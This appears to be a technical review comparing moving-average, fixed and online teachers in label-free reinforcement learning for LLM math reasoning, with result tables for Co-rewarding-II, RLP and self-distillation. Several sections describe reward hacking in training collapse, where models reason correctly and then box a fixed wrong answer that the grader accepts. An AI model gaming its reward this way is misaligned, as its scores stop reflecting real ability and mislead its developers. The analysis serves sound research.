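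The difference between the printed formula and the usual one hardly matters in runs this short. With the schedule set to the length of the run, the starting weights still make up 37% of the teacher after 200 steps and 23% after 300 under the printed formula, compared with 36% and 22% under the usual one.

The rising decay has a much larger effect. The table applies the printed formula over a run of 300 steps. The last column gives the step at which the student was where the teacher is now, assuming the student moves steadily.

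| Step | α | Starting weights left in the teacher | Teacher matches the student at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9916 | 49% | 21 |
| 150 | 0.9951 | 30% | 57 |
| 225 | 0.9986 | 23% | 83 |
| 300 | 1 | 23% | 90 |

In the first half of the run, the teacher moves as far as the student did in 57 steps. In the second half, it moves only about 33 steps' worth, mostly early on. During the last 75 steps, it absorbs less than 4% of the student's weights. By then the teacher is almost fixed, but it comes from an improved student instead of the base model.

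These figures assume one teacher update per training step. The formula implies this, since k counts training steps, but the published pseudocode places the update inside the loop over questions, which taken literally means 128 updates per step. At the starting decay, the teacher would then keep only 28% of its old weights after one step, and training would be close to online labelling for much of the run. The layout is probably loose notation, because the student's update is inside the same loop even though the student trained on batches of 128 questions. Anyone reproducing the method would need to settle this first, because the teacher's lag differs greatly between the two readings.

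### Results on DAPO-14k

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on up to three sets of mathematics problems. The largest set is DAPO-14k, the English part of the DAPO collection on which SRT collapsed. Training on it lasted 300 to 330 steps, about three passes through the questions.

The table gives scores in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, GSM8K has 1,319 school word problems, AMC has 83 harder competition problems and AIME 2024 has 30 that are harder still.

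| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.82 | 20.93 | 3.75 |
| Online majority vote | 78.6 | 91.66 | 50.00 | 11.25 |
| Fixed teacher | 78.0 | 88.40 | 51.66 | 15.94 |
| Moving-average teacher | 80.6 | 94.01 | 54.37 | 16.35 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.19 | 61.75 | 24.58 |

The moving-average teacher did better than the other two sources of pseudo-labels on all four tests. On MATH500, it produced 58% of the improvement that true answers did, compared with 44% for online votes and 39% for the fixed teacher. True answers had their largest relative advantage on AIME. The student trained on them wrote longer and longer solutions, while the Co-rewarding-II student's solutions stayed moderate in length. This may have limited the Co-rewarding-II student on problems that need many steps.

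Zhang and colleagues highlight the GSM8K result, where training without answers beat training with them, and suggest that GSM8K is easy enough for a model to do well without true labels. But before training, the model solved only 28% of these school word problems, which is strangely low for a model that solves 72% of competition problems. Many of its early failures were probably due to how it presented its answers, not to faulty arithmetic. Training that teaches the model to finish cleanly with one answer would raise this score whether or not the labels were right. GSM8K is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, and training with true answers did much better on the other three tests.

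The differences on MATH500 are also small. The two-point gap between online votes and the moving teacher is ten questions, and a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone. The tables give single scores with no spread between repeated runs, so the pattern across models is more informative than any one comparison.

The paper reports that Co-rewarding-II has an average relative gain of 12.90% over the best baselines on DAPO-14k, across three models and four tests. But comparing each published score with the best baseline on the same test gives an average of about 6.4%. Zhang and colleagues' conference slides, which leave out AIME, give 7.29%, close to the 7.2% that the same calculation gives for the other three tests. Two of the baselines reward confidence instead of agreement, and one of them scored 82.0% on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B-Base, higher than Co-rewarding-II.

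### Where the moving teacher gains little

Co-rewarding-II's advantage over online majority voting depended strongly on the training set. The table shows its gain or loss against this baseline in percentage points.

| Training set | Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-14k | Qwen3-8B-Base | +2.0 | +2.4 | +4.4 |
| DAPO-14k | Qwen3-4B-Base | +4.4 | +27.8 | +7.7 |
| DAPO-14k | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +7.0 | +7.7 | +2.1 |
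| MATH | Qwen3-8B-Base | +1.0 | +2.7 | +4.4 |
| MATH | Qwen3-4B-Base | +0.6 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.8 | +4.8 | +1.8 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-3B | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MATH | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +1.0 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| OpenRS | Qwen3-8B-Base | +2.0 | +6.7 | +1.1 |
| OpenRS | Qwen3-4B-Base | +0.6 | +25.1 | −2.3 |

On MATH500, the average gain was 4.5 points after training on DAPO-14k but only 0.9 after training on MATH. This fits SRT's experiments, in which online labelling worked for longer on the easier MATH problems. When online votes stay useful long enough for the policy to learn most of what it can from them, a lagging teacher helps less. The two very large gains on GSM8K mostly reflect a weak baseline, which scored only 64% with Qwen3-4B-Base after training on either DAPO-14k or OpenRS, but 90% after training on MATH.

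Online votes also did better when the training set was tiny. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the 83 AMC problems without their answers, then tested them on the same problems. For each problem, they measured the average accuracy of 64 attempts and whether at least one attempt was right.

| Model and measure | Before training | Online majority vote | Co-rewarding-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of 64 attempts | 17.32% | 44.35% | 41.64% |
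| Qwen2.5-7B, at least one right | 75.90% | 85.54% | 87.95% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of 64 attempts | 20.97% | 51.36% | 49.28% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, at least one right | 86.75% | 85.54% | 91.57% |

As in SRT's run on 30 AIME problems, the model may soon have settled on one answer to each question, leaving little danger of collapse. The lagging labels would then mainly have been out of date, which could explain why average accuracy was two to three points lower. The student's answers did stay more varied, however. Training on online votes slightly reduced the number of problems for which Qwen3-8B-Base gave at least one right answer, while Co-rewarding-II increased it.

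The method also did not always preserve other abilities. Training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with Co-rewarding-II lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of 14 subjects including law and physics, from 44.76% to 37.45%. The majority-vote baseline lowered it by only about 1.5 points. Co-rewarding-II raised Qwen3-8B-Base's MMLU-Pro score with all three training sets, so the loss may be specific to some models.

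### The moving teacher against a fixed one

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the teacher needs to be updated by running the same method with a frozen teacher. This teacher still generates eight new rollouts each time a question comes up, so the question's label can change by chance between passes, unlike the stored labels in SRT's experiment.

| Model and training set | Test | Online majority vote | Fixed teacher | Moving-average teacher |
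|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | MATH500 | 78.6% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| | AMC | 50.00% | 51.66% | 54.37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | MATH500 | 42.8% | 45.0% | 49.8% |
| | AMC | 17.62% | 17.92% | 19.73% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | MATH500 | 79.8% | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| | AMC | 49.09% | 51.51% | 53.46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | MATH500 | 46.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| | AMC | 20.48% | 22.29% | 22.59% |

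If GSM8K and AIME are included, the moving teacher did better in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other. Many of the individual gaps are small enough to be chance, but chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent result. The runs share models and training sets, so the 16 comparisons are not independent.

Freezing the teacher freezes both the labels and the reference model. Freezing the reference model restores the penalty for moving away from the starting point. Because this penalty is so small, staler labels are the more likely cause of the lower scores. A run with a fixed reference model and a separate moving teacher would distinguish the two effects.

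The ablation compares only these two teacher settings, so it shows that updating the teacher worked better than keeping it fixed, but not whether the decay was well chosen. A constant decay of 0.99, or a single refresh after about 80 steps, might have worked as well. The single refresh is a plausible alternative because the teacher moved so little in the second half of training.

### How accurate the labels were

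The drawback of a fixed teacher is that its pseudo-labels don't improve during training. With Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, they were right about 25% of the time throughout, while the moving teacher's labels became steadily more accurate. The accuracy of online labels rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. Zhang and colleagues saw the same three patterns with Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

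The fixed teacher's accuracy was bound to stay flat, since an unchanging model's accuracy can vary only with the questions in a batch and random sampling. The rise with the moving teacher is the important finding, because it means that the student's improvements made the labels more accurate, at least until the teacher almost stopped changing.

The two-answer model would not predict this rise from such a low starting point, but real questions have many possible wrong answers, and training on one question can improve the answers to others. Some of the rise may also come from better presentation of answers, as on GSM8K. If a base model often fails to finish with a readable answer, those attempts contribute nothing useful to the vote, and the model can learn to finish properly without getting better at mathematics.

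Even if a teacher is wrong on three questions out of four, its wrong labels may often have little effect. When the teacher's votes are scattered, a wrong answer can win with only two votes. The student may not give that answer in any of its eight rollouts, in which case the label has no effect. Wilson's result on unrelated errors also applies here.

The rising accuracy of the teacher's labels could hide a problem late in the run. At step 300, the teacher resembles the student at about step 90, so its labels would still look good if the student had started to get worse at step 200. The student's own accuracy is a better check. Zhang and colleagues tracked it on 5,000 held-out MATH problems and found that it stayed stable in every Co-rewarding-II run, while online majority voting collapsed in several of the same settings.

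### What a collapse damages

For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, Zhang and colleagues also tested the baselines on other subjects before and after they collapsed. The baselines in the table include majority voting and Self-Certainty, which rewards a model for predicting each next token confidently. One of these tests, CRUX, measures whether a model can work out what a short program does.

| Test | Majority vote, before | Majority vote, after | Self-Certainty, before | Self-Certainty, after |
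|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.4% | 2.8% | 68.4% | 2.8% |
| GSM8K | 64.06% | 4.85% | 44.81% | 3.34% |
| AMC | 40.81% | 1.36% | 35.39% | 2.71% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.17% | 0.00% | 8.85% | 0.00% |
| CRUX | 53.00% | 52.75% | 50.12% | 8.12% |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.06% | 50.19% | 48.84% | 29.71% |

Majority voting and Self-Certainty both destroyed the model's mathematics scores, but majority voting left its scores on programming and general subjects almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut the model learned, which was to reason in an orderly way and then put a fixed wrong answer in the box that the training program reads. The other tests don't take answers from that box. In one example, the model correctly simplified a continued fraction to 109/33, added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then gave 0 as its answer. Self-Certainty instead led to endless repetition, which spoils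 any kind of answer.

This agrees with Ye and colleagues, who found most of the damage in the last few tokens. It also suggests that much of the lost ability is still in the model. In the SRT run, however, the text became incoherent as well, so a collapse that starts in the answer may spread to the reasoning if training continues. That run also started from another model and used 32 rollouts per question, and either might explain the difference.

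The "before" figures match the majority-vote baseline's headline scores for this model on all seven tests that the two tables share, and the same is true of the confidence-based baselines. At least in this setting, the baselines' headline scores therefore come from checkpoints saved before collapse. If both runs had been evaluated after the majority-vote baseline collapsed, the advantage over it on MATH500 would have been about 75 points rather than 4.4.

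A researcher with a labelled validation set could use it to save the baseline's best checkpoint, which scores only a few points below Co-rewarding-II. Training with no true answers at all rules out that selection, so the researcher could end up with a baseline model that answers 0 to everything. In that setting, the lagging teacher's advantage is much larger than in the headline tables.

It also makes the fixed teacher look better. The fixed teacher's scores are close to those of online voting before collapse, as with SRT's stored labels, and the moving average adds a few points.

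### Adding paraphrased questions

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewording the questions to make it harder for the policy to earn reward by agreeing on wrong answers. In Co-rewarding-I, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each problem with a different story but the same answer, and the policy's majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. The labels come from the current policy rather than a lagged copy. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO-14k. Co-rewarding-III adds the moving-average teacher, whose majority answer to the paraphrase labels the student's answers to the original, and vice versa. This takes 32 rollouts per original question instead of 16. After training on DAPO-14k, it beat Co-rewarding-II in 7 of 12 comparisons on mathematics tests, so the paraphrases brought no clear benefit beyond the teacher's. Paraphrasing may still catch some mistakes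 caused by misleading wording, but it can't catch a policy that gives the same answer to every question, because that answer also agrees across paraphrases. Rewriting also requires a stronger model, which the teacher alone does not.

### How much 300 steps can show

The Co-rewarding-II runs lasted long enough for online voting to fail on the same data. This is good evidence that the moving teacher delays collapse, but much weaker evidence that it prevents collapse, because the runs were short relative to how slowly the teacher updates. Training lasted 170 to 220 steps on MATH and 100 to 130 on OpenRS. Even a 300-step run covers only about two of the teacher's half-lives, while BYOL's training covered about 900 of its own teacher's.

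Although the runs lasted only 330 steps, each step used 128 questions, for a total of about 42,000 question visits, more than twice as many as in SRT's 1,200 steps. The student therefore had plenty of opportunity to find a shortcut, but the teacher had few updates in which to absorb one, since its lag depends on the number of updates and not on the number of questions.

The two-answer model gives a rough idea of what such a run could show. With this schedule and the earlier student speed of η = 0.1, a teacher that starts wrong 51% of the time would be wrong about 54% of the time after 300 steps, and the student about 59%. This drift is slow enough that it could easily be mistaken for stable training, whereas with online labelling the wrong answer would take over completely within 100 steps.

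A longer run would not settle the question if the decay schedule were stretched to match. The decay depends on k/K, so a run of 3,000 steps would spend ten times as many steps at each decay value. The teacher would go through about 21 half-lives but would still almost stop changing near the end, and stable accuracy late in the run would partly reflect that slowdown. The training settings also list a cosine learning-rate schedule, which would normally slow the student towards the end as well.

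A stricter test would hold both the decay and the learning rate constant. With α = 0.99, a run of 3,000 steps would cover about 43 half-lives, so the starting weights would contribute almost nothing to the teacher long before the end. If the student were still accurate at the end, neither its original labels nor a schedule that slows the updates could explain it.

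## Lagging copies that score text instead of voting on answers

Some methods use token probabilities from a copy of the model rather than votes. They compare two versions of the model, one of which has information that the other lacks. In RLP (Reinforcement Learning Pre-training), the policy has the extra information, which is a thought it has just written. In several self-distillation methods from 2026, the teacher has extra information, such as an error message or a worked example.

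### Rewarding thoughts that help predict text

Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA developed RLP to teach models to reason using ordinary text, such as web pages and textbooks.

1. The training program picks a random token in a document. The policy reads the text before it and writes several thoughts about what should come next.
2. For each thought c, the policy calculates the probability of the token x that actually comes next, given the text and the thought.
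3. The teacher calculates the probability of the same token from the text alone.
4. The reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

 r(c) = ln p_policy(x | text, c) − ln p_teacher(x | text)

5. The update makes the tokens of better thoughts more likely. The teacher then moves towards the policy with a decay of 0.999.

Suppose a document reads "The train covered 120 km in 2 hours, so its average speed was 60 km/h", and the token to predict is "60". The teacher gives it a probability of 0.2. After a thought that divides 120 by 2, the policy gives it 0.4, so the reward is ln(0.4/0.2) = +0.69. After a thought that multiplies the numbers, the policy gives it 0.1, and the reward is −0.69.

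### Whether RLP's decay matters

Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose a decay of 0.999 as a compromise between a frozen teacher and no lag. The policy would drift too far from a frozen teacher. For example, if training raised the policy's probability for "60" to 0.4 even with an irrelevant thought, a frozen teacher still at 0.2 would give that thought a reward of +0.69. With no lag, the reward might shrink towards zero, and the policy might learn degenerate strategies, such as predicting badly without a thought so that any thought appears to help. A useful thought could still earn a reward, however, because the same weights can predict better with the thought than without it.

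These arguments concern the size of the reward, but the update uses only differences between rewards. As in RLOO, a thought's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other thoughts about the same token. The teacher's term is the same for every thought about that token, so it cancels. The table shows this for the two thoughts about the train.

| Thought | Probability of "60" | Reward if the teacher gives 0.2 | Reward if the teacher gives 0.05 | Advantage in both cases |
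|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides | 0.4 | +0.69 | +2.08 | +1.39 |
| Multiplies | 0.1 | −0.69 | +0.69 | −1.39 |

In the published algorithm, changing the decay would therefore change the recorded rewards but not the trained model. The teacher would matter if the algorithm compared rewards across different tokens or documents. The main ablations vary the number of thoughts, their length and the strength of a KL penalty, but not the decay.

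RLP improved the models. On a set of mathematics and science tests, the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary next-token training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. For Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a larger model, the average was 61.3% with RLP and 42.8% without it. After both versions received the same further training, which included true answers, the gap shrank to 2.8 points (68.1% against 65.3%). Some of the early gain probably came from presenting answers better, since the 12-billion-parameter model without RLP scored 80% on MATH500 but only 24% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro.

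### Why real text anchors the reward

RLP rewards the policy for predicting a token from the document, and the policy can't change that token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the teacher's cross-entropy minus the policy's. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the token that comes next in the document. So for a given teacher, the policy can raise its expected reward only by predicting real text better.

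A policy that always predicted "1" would score very badly on this measure. If it gave "60" a probability of 0.001, its reward in the train example would be ln(0.001/0.2) = −5.3. Majority voting would give the same policy full reward.

Scoring text can also help a model recover from a collapsed state, which a unanimous vote cannot do. If the policy and teacher both gave "60" a probability of 0.001, a thought that raised it to 0.01 would still receive a reward of +2.3.

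The KL ablation fits this account. The average score was 42.2% without a penalty for moving away from the starting model and about 41.4% with either of two such penalties. Since the teacher also doesn't affect the updates, the text itself seems to have been enough to keep these runs useful.

RLP's reward is only as accurate as the text. If a document wrongly gives the speed as 70 km/h, RLP rewards the policy for predicting 70. But learning the mistake does not make it more common in the documents, so there is no feedback loop. RLP also needs a continuation to predict, so it can't replace voting on a question whose answer nobody has written down.

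### Teachers that see feedback or a demonstration

The self-distillation methods also depend on outside information, often including correct answers. Their experiments are therefore evidence about how fast a teacher should change, but they don't test whether a model can train safely without labels.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The student attempts a programming problem, and a program runs the code against tests. The teacher then receives the problem with any error messages and, if another of the student's attempts passed, that solution. It doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how likely each token of the student's answer is, given the extra information. The advantage of a token is

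A = ln (teacher's probability / student's probability)

For example, suppose the student writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is to leave out n. If the student gave the token that includes n a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the token's advantage is ln(0.3/0.9) = −1.10. Tokens to which both give the same probability get an advantage of 0. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

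On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the teacher receives an expert demonstration for each question. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of examples by itself and 100% with the demonstrations. After self-distillation, it scored 70.6% without them, compared with 63.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

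### Current, fixed and moving teachers

Three of these projects report numerical results for different teachers. *Vision-OPD* (2026) trains models to notice fine details in images, and Guo and colleagues ran the chemistry experiment in which the teacher could see a successful answer.

| Experiment | Current student as teacher | Fixed teacher | Moving-average teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues, best accuracy in 90 steps | 36.1% | 48.8% | 49.3% (α = 0.99) |
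| *Vision-OPD*, average score | near 0 | 79.40 | 79.68 (α = 0.95) |
| Guo and colleagues, accuracy after 100 steps | stopped at step 16 | 69.7% | 71.3% (α = 0.96) |

A teacher with no lag failed in all three experiments, even with outside information. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* attributes such failures to small random changes in token probabilities that the feedback loop amplifies. A falling training loss may hide the problem. In *PE-OPSD*, the loss fell quickly at a decay of 0.9, but the images eventually scored below those of the untrained generator.

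The choice between a fixed and a moving teacher mattered much less. The moving average scored 0.3 to 1.6 points higher, and the half-point difference that Hübotter and colleagues found is smaller than the standard error of the fixed teacher's score (0.7 points).

Another of their teachers suggests that such small gaps mean little. This "trust-region" teacher combines the probabilities of the starting and current models, both with the feedback:

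teacher's probability ∝ (starting model's probability)^0.99 × (current model's probability)^0.01

If the current model's probability ratio between two tokens is ten times the starting model's, this teacher's ratio is only 2.3% higher than the starting model's. The teacher is almost fixed, yet it scored 50.6%, higher than both the fixed teacher and the moving average.

A fixed teacher probably does well here because it sees the error messages from each new attempt, even though its weights don't change. Co-rewarding-II's fixed teacher had only the questions, so its votes stayed at the accuracy of the starting model. A student can also surpass a fixed teacher that receives feedback. Before training, the SDPO teacher solved about 42% of problems when it wrote answers with the feedback, while the student trained by a fixed teacher reached 48.8% without feedback.

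*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, counts only one comparison of teacher update rules that keeps the extra information the same. That count leaves out several of the ablations above, but few experiments vary the decay itself. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains models to handle private information appropriately, does vary it. A decay of 0.9999 was too slow, while 0.99 could give better final scores but made training less stable, so the researchers chose 0.999.

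### When a moving teacher adds to a bias

Extra information can also change the teacher's style. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." even though they had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed these phrases.

A simplified calculation, not taken from these papers, shows how a moving teacher could strengthen such a habit. Suppose the extra information always doubles the odds that the teacher gives to a certain phrase. At each step, the student moves a fraction η of the way towards the teacher, measured in log-odds. With a fixed teacher, the student's odds double once and then stop. A moving teacher absorbs the student's new habit, and the extra information doubles the odds again. Once the drift is steady, each doubling takes

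1/η + α/(1 − α) steps

The second term is the teacher's lag. With η = 0.1, the times are:

| Teacher | Steps per doubling |
|---|---|
| Current student (α = 0) | 10 |
| α = 0.95 | 29 |
| α = 0.99 | 109 |
| α = 0.999 | 1,009 |
| Fixed | one doubling in total |

This drift slows in proportion to the length of the lag, but only a fixed teacher stops it. The calculation assumes that the information has the same effect however common the phrase becomes. Feedback about a specific error should have less effect once the student stops making that error.

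*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar loop in which training makes the student more confident, and adding the student's weights to the teacher makes the teacher more confident too. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a teacher updated with a decay of 0.95 shortened responses and damaged performance more than a fixed teacher did. Shorter answers aren't always worse, though. On science and tool-use tasks with Qwen3-8B, SDPO's answers averaged 256 tokens, compared with 821 for GRPO, and were usually more accurate.

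### Choosing when to refresh

Guo and colleagues also varied how often they replaced the teacher with a copy of the student. Replacing it every two steps resulted in 22.5% accuracy after 100 steps. Intervals from 3 to 20 steps gave between 59.6% and 67.3%, all below the fixed teacher's accuracy. Only the 50-step interval beat the fixed teacher, but that schedule updates the teacher only once before the end of a 100-step run, so the result is little evidence about repeated updates.

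Frequent refreshes also caused trouble in *VISD* (2026), a method for reasoning about video. Refreshing the teacher every ten steps led to larger and less stable updates than using a moving average, which finished with the best reward.

Guo and colleagues refreshed the copy only when three conditions were met, to avoid copying the student at a bad moment. A minimum number of steps must have passed since the last refresh, the student's recent average reward must have risen by a set margin since then, and its longest responses must not be too long compared with the average. After 300 steps and only three refreshes, accuracy was 80.6%, 9.3 points higher than with the moving average.

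The reward condition works because the reward in this experiment depends on true answers. In majority-vote training, the same condition could allow a refresh during a collapse, because the pseudo-reward rises then too. The length condition might detect a student whose text had become long and incoherent, but it could miss one that reasoned normally and changed only its final answer.

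## Long runs and the argument that collapse is only postponed

Even a well-timed refresh only gives the teacher what the student has already learned. He et al. argue that a reward based entirely on a model's own outputs can only strengthen the preferences the model started with. Accuracy rises while those preferences are mostly right, then falls at a time that depends on the starting model rather than on engineering choices. If they are right, a lagging teacher can only postpone collapse.

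### The sharpening theorem

The argument starts from a single update. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the latest policy. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best possible policy raises it to

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64% after one full update, 83% after a second and 93% after a third. A real update moves p only part of the way to p*.

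The theorem assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes and that every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to p*. Under these assumptions, p approaches 1, and the final policy produces only solutions that reach the original majority answer, in the same relative proportions as the starting model did.

The proof follows the remaining probability, ε = 1 − p. An update that covers a fraction η of the distance multiplies ε by

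1 − η (a − 1)(1 − ε) / (a − (a − 1) ε), where a = e^(1/β)

This factor is always below 1 and gets smaller as ε shrinks, so ε cannot settle above zero. When ε is close to zero, the factor is about 1 − η(1 − 1/a). With β = 1 and η = 0.1, ε then halves about every 11 updates. The printed proof has a reversed inequality here, but the conclusion still holds because no later factor exceeds the first.

The result depends on measuring the KL divergence from the latest policy. If the penalty were always measured from the starting model, the probability of the answer in the example would stop rising at 64%. With the coefficient of 0.001 that SRT used, however, a would be e^1000, and the limit would be indistinguishable from 100%.

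### What sharpening does not explain

Under these assumptions, the model ends up giving the starting model's majority answer to every training question. Its accuracy on those questions would approach the starting model's majority-vote accuracy and stay there. That explains the early improvement, but not a fall to near zero. For accuracy to fall that far, the majority answer would have to change from right to wrong on many questions, which the first assumption rules out.

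He and colleagues checked the assumption by training on one question at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. In four such runs, the majority answer stayed the same, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Because each question was trained alone, these runs did not test whether training on other questions could change its majority answer.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority-vote labels and found that label accuracy declined steadily before the models' performance dropped sharply. When they used true answers to mask the wrong labels, performance stayed stable. This is good evidence that wrong labels become more common during ordinary training and cause the collapse.

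The assumption can also fail in a way that helps. He and colleagues trained two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without the answers. The table compares the trained models' average accuracy with the limit pure sharpening would set.

| Model | Majority of 1,024 solutions before training | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

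Both models did better than their own earlier majority votes, one by about three problems out of 30 and the other by about five. Training on some questions must have changed the models' most common answers to others.

A further experiment by He et al. shows the same influence between questions, although it rewarded solutions to which the model assigned high probability instead of using votes. They trained the model separately on each of six problems where the most rewarded solution was usually wrong. The model's answers to two unseen problems still changed from wrong to right.

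These exceptions matter for lagging teachers because lag can help or harm only when majorities change, and the theorem does not cover that case. If the majority never changed, an old copy of the model would supply the same labels as the current policy, apart from sampling noise.

### Rise and fall in the experiments

The main evidence that collapse is inevitable is therefore experimental. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO dataset with GRPO, using 64 questions per step, eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the pseudo-reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

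They then varied the settings one at a time:

| Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Weights updated after every question | Collapse within 20 steps |
| 32 rollouts per question | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 rollouts per question | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 rollouts per question | Stable for one pass through the data, about 270 steps |
| Most stable settings combined, in a longer run | Collapse at around 1,000 steps |

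A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. More rollouts made the votes more reliable but also made collapse happen sooner. The researchers attribute the earlier collapse to a stronger push towards the majority answer.

Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence had different weaknesses. Rewarding the probability of a whole solution led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Self-Certainty was the most robust to changes of setting, but it improved the model only a little.

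Changing the settings moved the collapse from step 20 to step 1,000, so engineering choices clearly affect its timing. The claim that the starting model determines the timing holds better for comparisons between models. In one set of runs with the same deliberately aggressive settings, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with true answers, and their ranking stayed fairly stable when the settings changed.

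He et al. propose choosing models for further training by their time to collapse, a measure they describe as needing no true answers. But their definition of collapse does require true answers, because it is the point where the pseudo-reward agrees with the true reward on less than 1% of rollouts.

The early collapse in the first row of the table also has two possible explanations. He and colleagues attribute it to rewards that go out of date because the policy changes many times between one set of rollouts and the next. But updating after every question gives 64 updates per step, so 20 steps contain 1,280 updates. The longest run made one update per step and collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The counts are not strictly comparable, because updates based on one question are noisier than those based on 64, but the number of updates may account for much of the difference.

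### Fixed labels with old solutions

One experiment appears to show that fixed labels fail too. He et al. sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions, used the votes as fixed labels, and then made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The pseudo-reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on all three tests fell to zero.

SRT's stored labels also came from the starting model, yet that run was stable, probably because its policy kept writing new solutions and a drift towards a constant answer would have lowered its reward. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the policy trained only on old solutions, so if it drifted towards answering 1, no new rollouts would show the change and nothing would penalise it.

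The experiment therefore shows that repeated updates on old solutions can ruin a model, but it does not test a fixed teacher that labels new solutions. A pseudo-reward of 1.0 also does not prove that the policy had learned the 1,024 stored answers. He and colleagues define this reward as agreement among a question's rollouts, so a policy that always gave the same answer would also score 1.0.

### Why small datasets can be safer

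He and colleagues found one reliable way to avoid collapse in their setting, which was to train on few questions. They drew subsets of 32 to 16,384 questions from DAPO and trained on each for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with every subset of 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions using three random seeds.

The proposed explanation is that a model's answers to a few questions can settle through small, local changes, while a larger set requires broader changes that can affect its answers to everything. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value for 512 questions.

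In another run, the researchers chose 32 questions on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Evidently, wrong labels cause a collapse only if they also push the model towards a habit that spreads to other questions.

When training lasts for one pass through each dataset, larger datasets get more training steps, so collapse that seems to come from dataset size may come from the longer run. He et al. saw clear signs of collapse on sets of 40,000 and 56,000 questions but not on the smaller MATH set. At 64 questions per step, the larger sets took about 625 and 875 steps, and MATH took only about 125. The subset experiment is stronger evidence about dataset size because every run had the same number of steps.

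### Whether the argument covers lagging teachers

None of these experiments used a lagging teacher. He and colleagues' classification of methods includes only the paraphrase form of Co-rewarding, in which the current policy supplies the votes. RLP does use a lagging copy, but they group it with methods that use outside information because it rewards the prediction of real text. For moving-average teachers, the claim that collapse is inevitable therefore rests only on argument.

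The argument still has some force. A moving-average teacher contains only past versions of the policy, so it provides no independent check for wrong answers. In the two-answer model, using such a teacher does not change the possible final states, and in one of them both copies are always wrong.

A defender of lag can accept all this and still argue that a teacher can prevent a collapse without new information, as long as its labels do not shift to match a shortcut the policy has learned. A fixed teacher's labels never shift, but they keep repeating its mistakes. A moving teacher can also prevent a collapse if the policy's real improvements last and its harmful changes are brief.

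Co-rewarding-II gives this reply some support, since its labels became more accurate on data where the accuracy of online votes fell to almost zero. Speech recognition gives it more support, because some moving teachers stayed stable for dozens of half-lives. But those speech models started with true transcripts, and a falling learning rate may have helped some of them stay stable.

For voted answers, the available runs are too short to settle the dispute:

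| Run | Steps | Questions per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRT, no lag | 1,200 | 16 | Collapsed, after peaking at 400 to 600 steps |
| He and colleagues, no lag, most stable settings | about 1,000 | 64 | Collapsed |
| Co-rewarding-II, moving-average teacher | up to 330 | 128 | Stable |

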